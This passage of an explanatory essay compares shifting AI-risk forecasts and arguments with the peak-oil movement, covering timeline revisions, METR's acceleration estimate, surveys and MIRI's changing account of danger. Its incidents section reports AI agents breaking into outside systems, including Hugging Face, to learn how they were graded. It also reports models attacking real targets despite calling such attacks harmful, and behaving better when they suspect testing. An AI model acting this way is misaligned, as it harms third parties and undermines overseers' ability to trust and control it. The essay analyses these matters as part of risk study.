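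The measures behind the 65 percent figure varied widely. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI had sped up software research by only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65 percent came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply there pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The coding result also depended on which forecast was used for comparison. The length of task that AI could reliably complete was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

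During 2026 the group's medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mostly to new data. The length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling faster than the authors had thought, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from ones that take a person three years to ones that take one year. He based this second change on his impression of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on a measurement. At a doubling every 4 months, it brings his forecast forward by 4 × log₂ 3, or a little over 6 months, which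 is about a third of the change in his median.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a new yardstick, the "uplift" that AI gives to programmers. If AI lets them work twice as fast, uplift is 2. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

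Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which means May 2028. The present uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4, while an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found only 1.04 to 1.2 and probably underestimated it. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only a year, to May 2029. Because growth is exponential, a large error about the present changes the date little, which makes these forecasts look robust. Hubbert's curve looked robust for the same reason. An error about the growth rate matters more. If the doubling time were 10 months, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become 42.

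The August update also raised the scenario's grade, to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace. The authors had stopped counting some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those, SWE-bench, was among the worst misses, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving it out. They disclosed the change and admitted that they might have unintentionally chosen estimates that confirmed what they already believed.

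### The November forecast

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

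The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders are in a similar position to the oil analysts who had to guess how much Saudi Arabia could pump.

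Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. They named the METR report as the biggest reason for the change.

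They calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, since attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI in compound terms gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4 percent.

When a result is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that METR had a 60 percent chance of reporting a doubling if the large acceleration was real and a 10 percent chance if it wasn't. Someone who trusted the model's 4 percent should then believe in the acceleration with a probability of only 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.096), or 20 percent. The group believed METR instead and looked for the error in its own model, without reaching a firm conclusion. The most suspicious part is a change made eleven months earlier,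 in the December 2025 model, which gave later dates largely because the group assumed that AI would do less to speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate directly contradicts that assumption.

There is other evidence of faster progress, but it doesn't settle the point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's baseline may therefore already include much of the acceleration that Epoch found.

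### Doubts about 2027

Karthik Tadepalli had second thoughts two weeks after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate its own research, but think that obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, will then slow it down. The forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI depends on AI overcoming those obstacles, and METR's evidence has no bearing on whether it will.

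Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic's researchers may have had more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but that is a different quantity. If AI's share of the acceleration were 40 percent instead of 80, the 1.7 would fall to about 1.3. It would also fall to about 1.3 if AI's share stayed at 80 percent but the overall acceleration matched the 1.4-fold estimate.

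The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that some people were overreacting. He also complained that many should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along. The two complaints are compatible, because someone who ignores a trend for months may easily overreact to one report.

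The group's other calculations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. It got the earliest date by discarding every run of its own model that doesn't match METR's estimate, and the latest by extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic is a major source for several of these methods, so their rough agreement is weaker support than if each used separate evidence.

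### Earlier dates and surveys

AI forecasting already had a long record of missed dates. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known forecaster of disaster from AI, helped to found an institute that around 2001 expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably in about 2008 or 2010. By 2021 he was attacking other people's dates. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects estimates based on the computing power of the brain.

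One of his targets was the roboticist Hans Moravec, and commenters on the post argued over what Moravec had predicted. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists him as promising computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. Commenters who went back to his 1988 book found that he had expected the necessary computing power to be available in a $10 million supercomputer by then, and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. One also cited a passage that put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. Like Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 article, the book was more careful in some passages than in others.

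The archive is a poor guide to the field's accuracy because it includes only predictions that failed or are still open. A forecaster who said something would take fifty years and saw it happen in five is unlikely to appear there.

Surveys avoid part of that problem by asking many researchers the same question. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would match or exceed humans in all areas by 2058. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant change in 2019, but the people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076. After ChatGPT appeared, the date by which researchers gave machines even odds of outperforming humans at every task moved earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The forecast wait fell from 38 years to 24, contrary to the old joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away.

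These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, however. In 2023 respondents to the same survey gave even odds that all occupations would be automated by 2116, although machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. The answers to these two similar questions differ by 69 years, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

### Forecasters who expected too little

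Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

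Todd included his own mistakes. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September. He had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off than Todd, with a median forecast of about 2054 for solving a famous open problem.

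Todd's headline is a little too sweeping. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right, and that only one of the benchmark forecasts was badly low. Respondents to the same survey predicted 88 percent for SWE-bench, but the actual score was 81. Todd may have been too optimistic about the AI companies' revenue, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. But even *AI 2027*, which many people had considered wildly aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

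The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Peak oil has no good equivalent, because its advocates kept moving their dates later as production passed the supposed limit. Patterson's date, for example, moved from 2014 to 2015 and then to 2019. A steady drift in one direction would suggest that the AI Futures Project was revising too little each time, as the IEA may have done with its demand figures for 2035. The three consecutive moves towards earlier dates in 2026 are too few to show such a bias, since three tosses of a fair coin all match a quarter of the time.

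### How the revisions hold up

The AI Futures Project published each of its revisions with reasons, corrected an error in its own graph, and wrote about why its model had failed. Most peak oil advocates did nothing similar, though Friedemann and Laherrère each announced a change.

The November forecast is also risky, because by the end of 2027 readers can compare it with the views of people who thought Top-Expert-Dominating AI was unlikely by then. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives it a 50 percent chance by that date and one who gives it 10 percent. The reader's trust in the bolder forecaster should rise to 83 percent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)) if the AI arrives in time and fall to 36 percent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9)) if it doesn't. A miss would be embarrassing, especially after such a confident title, but it would not refute a 50 percent forecast.

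Scoring the other milestones will be harder. A company may never have to choose between its human researchers and its AI, so outsiders would have to guess which it would prefer. Since August the group has also made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. If the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the group could fairly say that its stated conditions weren't met, as the IEA can about peak demand. But it would do well to specify how large a slowdown would count as not meeting them.

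The group's changes of measure look more like the peak oil movement's habits. It relied on the length of coding tasks in April, preferred uplift in August, and used METR's estimate of acceleration in November. It gave a good reason for the August change, which was that nobody knew how long a task an Automated Coder would need to be able to complete. All three of Kokotajlo's methods also gave similar dates in August, so he wasn't choosing the only measure that suited him.

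The group changed its practical advice as well as its dates in response to the evidence. In November it called for an urgent pause or slowdown in the most advanced AI development, because it thought companies were not on track to control a Superhuman AI Researcher. That conclusion depends partly on the date, since a company with ten years to prepare would be better placed than one with ten months. It is less clear whether the fear itself depends on the date.

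### Can the danger do without a date?

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". That December MIT Technology Review published interviews with people who study or advocate AI safety. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article in Obsolete by the journalist who conducted the interviews, reports that most of his interviewees had moved their dates for AGI slightly later in the past year but were as committed as ever. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

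This resembles Friedemann's remark that nobody needs to guess an exact date for the peak, but Russell's position is easier to defend. Friedemann had just used the passing of a date as confirmation, whereas Russell was describing a danger that would arise whenever machines became more capable than people, unless someone had already learned to control them.

Even so, a later date should reduce concern without removing it. Suppose that AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes within ten years, and a 5 percent chance if it comes later, because researchers will have had longer to make it safe. Someone who lowers the chance of arrival within ten years from 70 to 50 percent should then lower the total risk from 15.5 to 12.5 percent, assuming that AGI comes eventually. One of those interviewed, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, was relieved by the delay, saying, "Thank God we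 have more time."

The interviews are weak evidence about how the wider field reacted. The journalist spoke to 20 people chosen because they study or campaign for AI safety, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone who had stopped worrying. The follow-up survey of peak oil believers had the same problem. The setback also proved a poor guide to later forecasts, since the AI Futures Project was moving its dates earlier again within four months.

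Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave the most useful answer because she named a time limit. She said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on the problem. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047, well within her limit, so her argument would still hold if Kokotajlo's dates were wrong and nothing remarkable happened in 2027. But nobody can refute it by pointing out that AGI hasn't arrived until the 2050s, so for now it has to rest on how convincingly people can explain what AI would do.

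## How AI risk arguments have changed their account of the danger

People who fear AI have changed their explanation of the danger more than their conclusion. In the 2000s they mostly described a machine that would follow its instructions too literally. They now more often describe one that understands its instructions but pursues something else. In both accounts, the machine could kill everyone. Peak oil advocates also kept their conclusion when they shifted their argument from barrels of oil to net energy, debt and prices, so it matters whether people who fear AI had better reasons for changing theirs.

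### A machine that does exactly what it is told

Around 2007, Yudkowsky published a parable about a machine that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the machine throws her out. He argued that people value many things, and that a wish that omits one of them can be fatal.

Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, used the film *Fantasia* as an example in a 2017 talk. In the film, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". Suppose a machine scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After one filling it is 99 percent sure of success, so its expected score is 0.99. Another bucket raises that to 0.999, and a wet floor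 doesn't lower the score, so the machine keeps pouring.

The other part of the account was a sudden jump in ability. MIRI's writers imagined a "seed", a fairly simple program that would improve itself until it far surpassed people, while keeping the goal its programmers gave it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, explained that nobody could just tell the seed to be good, because the instruction would have to be written in code and "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". If the jump was fast, there would be no time to correct a mistake.

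MIRI still expects a fast jump in AI capabilities. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has clear rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing against itself. Language models have taken years to move through the range of human ability, one kind of task at a time.

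### What language models changed

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to give answers people approve of. Users tell it in English what they want, and nobody writes its goal as a formula. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what its users meant.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI more optimistic. He distinguished three things:

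- understanding human values, which a machine might do silently or lie about
- identifying them, which means giving people a usable function that sorts good outcomes from bad ones
- caring about them, which means acting on them

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that GPT-4 might not care about them. But he argued that MIRI had said it would be hard to get a machine to identify good outcomes, and that this had turned out to be fairly easy. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

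Soares had already given the usual reply. He recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". He conceded that language models don't fit one possible premise of the argument, that humanity would be completely foreign to the AI, though he didn't remember anyone relying on it. Bensinger conceded more, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, before it could match people at science.

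### What the old texts say

Both sides can find support in MIRI's technical agenda of 2017, which Barnett quotes at length. According to the agenda, builders must make a system pursue the intended goals as well as work them out. People, for example, know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Soares gave the same reply in the dispute six years later. But the agenda also calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's intentions in a form a machine can read, and proposes that machines learn them instead. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

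Bensinger's essay about the seed, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", supports Barnett's position. Its genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given but not about what the programmers meant by it, so the disaster comes from bad specification. The title later became a slogan for a different failure, in which the machine never adopts the goal at all.

MIRI therefore expected two difficulties, and language models greatly reduced one of them. How much that should matter depends on how hard each had seemed. To take invented numbers, suppose that in 2015 someone gave programmers a 30 percent chance of specifying human values well enough and, if they managed that, a 20 percent chance of making a machine pursue them. Success required both, so its chance was 6 percent. If language models raise the first figure to 90 percent, the chance of success triples to 18 percent, but failure is still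 82 percent likely. If the first figure had already been 95 percent, GPT-4 would not have raised the chance of success. Soares's remark about "no easy task" suggests that his figure was well below that.

The argument over peak oil and conventional crude was much the same. Campbell and Laherrère did specify conventional oil in 1998, and MIRI did say that a machine must be made to care. But both also published broader claims that events contradicted, and some of their followers remembered only the claims that held up. One reviewer of Barnett's post, writing as a member of the same community, thought its members had plainly changed their minds between 2007 and 2023 and that much of the response had been defensive. The reviewer also complained that Yudkowsky had added a disclaimer to his parable, "implausibly denying that it is an AI parable". A year later, Barnett admitted that his careless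 wording had helped people misread him.

Peak oil advocates who retreated to predicting a peak in conventional crude alone lost most of their reason for alarm. The narrower claim about AI still supports alarm, because a powerful machine that understands people but doesn't care about them would be at least as dangerous as one that misunderstands them.

The AI argument is weaker when judged by whether the opposite evidence would have counted. If GPT-4 had behaved like the broom, MIRI would surely have cited it, so its good behaviour ought to count a little against the argument. There is not much sign that it did. In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky had announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In 2025 he and Soares wrote in their book *If Anyone Builds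 It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth, a passage quoted by The Decoder. By then he no longer relied on the complexity of human values, having written that existing techniques could not ensure that an AI would meet even the simple goal of not killing everyone.

### Nanotechnology

Before he feared AI, Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. He claimed it would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). He was about 20 at the time and favoured building a superintelligence quickly, partly because he hoped it would prevent such disasters.

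Yudkowsky didn't turn to the dangers of AI in response to his failed nanotechnology forecast. He was already writing about them by 2007, three years before the forecast's date of 2010. He had also come to see AI as the threat rather than the remedy, and the passing of 2010 can't have caused that.

The episode still counts against his judgement, because he was confident about both the end of humanity and its date, and was wrong. But a forecast he made at 20 is weak evidence of what he thinks 25 years later. The Guardian's reviewer, who raised it as a criticism, conceded that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

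### Agents, automated research and gradual loss of control

The newer accounts start from systems that companies already have. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in August 2026, gives a typical version in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He argues that companies are racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the resulting agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, may have "drives and desires" that differ from those of anyone overseeing them. He also argues that competition leads every company to spend too little on safety.

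The older account of the danger described a seed, a single program that rewrote its own code. The newer one describes automated research, in which a company's AI does more and more of the work of designing its successor. This version is much easier to check. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is rough evidence for it, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

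In a third account, people gradually hand over decisions to AI because it is cheaper and usually better, until they can no longer steer the result or take the decisions back. This requires no villain or sudden jump. The researcher Paul Christiano described something like this in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. It resembles the "long grind" that one peak oil believer came to expect, and it is hard to test for the same reason. But Christiano wrote the essay years before GPT-4, so he wasn't trying to save a theory that language models had undermined.

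Some people who work on AI risk accept that current systems are mostly aligned but don't expect this to last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned", meaning that their goals are mostly the ones their developers intended. He found it hard to choose between trusting the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and those of a typical person, but he was still very worried about future models. David Hughes reasoned similarly about shale oil, although he gave quantities and dates.

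### The incidents of 2026

Proponents of all these accounts had new incidents to explain in 2026. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

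The rate was far higher in a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Neither figure measures how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use, because the 43 runs came from a single hacking exercise and most of the 481 million transcripts presumably offered no opportunity for such actions.

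The OpenAI case fits the older account better than Barnett might have expected. In 2023 he wrote that he didn't think near-future AI would fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at any similar task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no trouble understanding English, but they seem to have pursued a good grade without regard to what anyone wanted the test for, much as the broom kept filling the cauldron after it was full.

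Another small example fits the newer account, in which a model can know that an action is harmful without caring. The UK institute replayed its scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, which suggests that training can help, but they also said more often that they were being tested, and they may have behaved better for that reason.

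A more mundane explanation is that the companies were careless. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents involving Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Both explanations can be true, since a misconfigured test explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer but not why it broke in.

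### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its models as of July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic supported the rating with separate claims that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment nobody had noticed was very unlikely to affect everything they did, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model tried to cause one.

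METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says the company redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

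If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about whether alignment is hard. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this year was 1 percent if alignment is hard and 0.5 percent if it is easy, because the models are too weak to do much harm either way. A year without one then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 0.99/0.995, a drop of about half a percent. This reason for reassurance also disappears as the models improve, though one based on their motives might not.

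Better measurements would help, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for telling whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has improved a model's motives or only taught it to pass. This difficulty is real, but it lets advocates count bad behaviour as evidence and discount good behaviour as a performance. Some peak oil advocates treated high and low prices in the same way. As with peak oil, the remedy is for advocates to specify beforehand what good behaviour would convince them.

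### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI is a normal technology, like electricity. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades, and they think people can control it by fairly ordinary means. They reject the premise that AI needs a theory to explain a kind of catastrophe unique to it.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised that position after the incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they list three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking.

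They still see the incidents mainly as security problems. Known methods of control, such as restricting what agents can reach, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they expect more from further work on control than from work on AI's motives. They prefer to defend against specific dangers, including hacking and biological weapons, instead of treating any rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest enough. If control falls behind, they can attribute it to too little investment, much as the AI Futures Project can explain a missed forecast if somebody slows development down.

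Kapoor and Narayanan also claim a success. They had predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would appear while it was still fairly harmless, and in 2026 agents misbehaved clumsily, did limited damage and caused an outcry. But early warnings are useful only if somebody notices them, and some took months to be discovered or disclosed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, but the company only began to admit it at the end of July. One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January, and the company found it in August.

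The sceptics have also kept their conclusion while changing part of their argument. They announced the change and said what they had got wrong, unlike most peak oil advocates and unlike MIRI after GPT-4.

### How closely the revisions match

Most of the peak oil revisions have some AI counterpart, but few match closely. The shift from fearing too little oil to fearing too much has no counterpart. The equivalent would be a shift from worrying that powerful AI will come too soon to worrying that it will come too late. Yudkowsky's early change of mind about AI went in the other direction.

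| Peak oil revision | Nearest AI counterpart | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast always meant conventional crude | The argument was always about caring, not understanding | Strong on the wording, weak on the consequences |
| Net energy matters more than barrels | The speed-up of programmers matters more than the length of tasks AI can do | Weak, since both measures gave similar dates |
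| Shale oil is real but will soon decline | Present models behave well but future ones may not | Fair, though Hughes gave dates and quantities |
| The crisis will come from prices or debt instead of geology | The danger comes from drives learned in training instead of badly written goals | Fair, though MIRI had described the newer cause by 2017 |
| High and low prices both confirm the theory | Bad behaviour confirms the danger and good behaviour may be an act | Fair, though models do sometimes notice that they are being tested |
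| A long grind instead of a collapse | Gradual loss of control | Weak, since Christiano described it before GPT-4 |
| A later date for the peak | A later date for powerful AI | Weak, since AI dates have also moved earlier |
| Public recantation | Partial concessions by Soares and Bensinger | Weak |
| Too much oil instead of too little | None | None |
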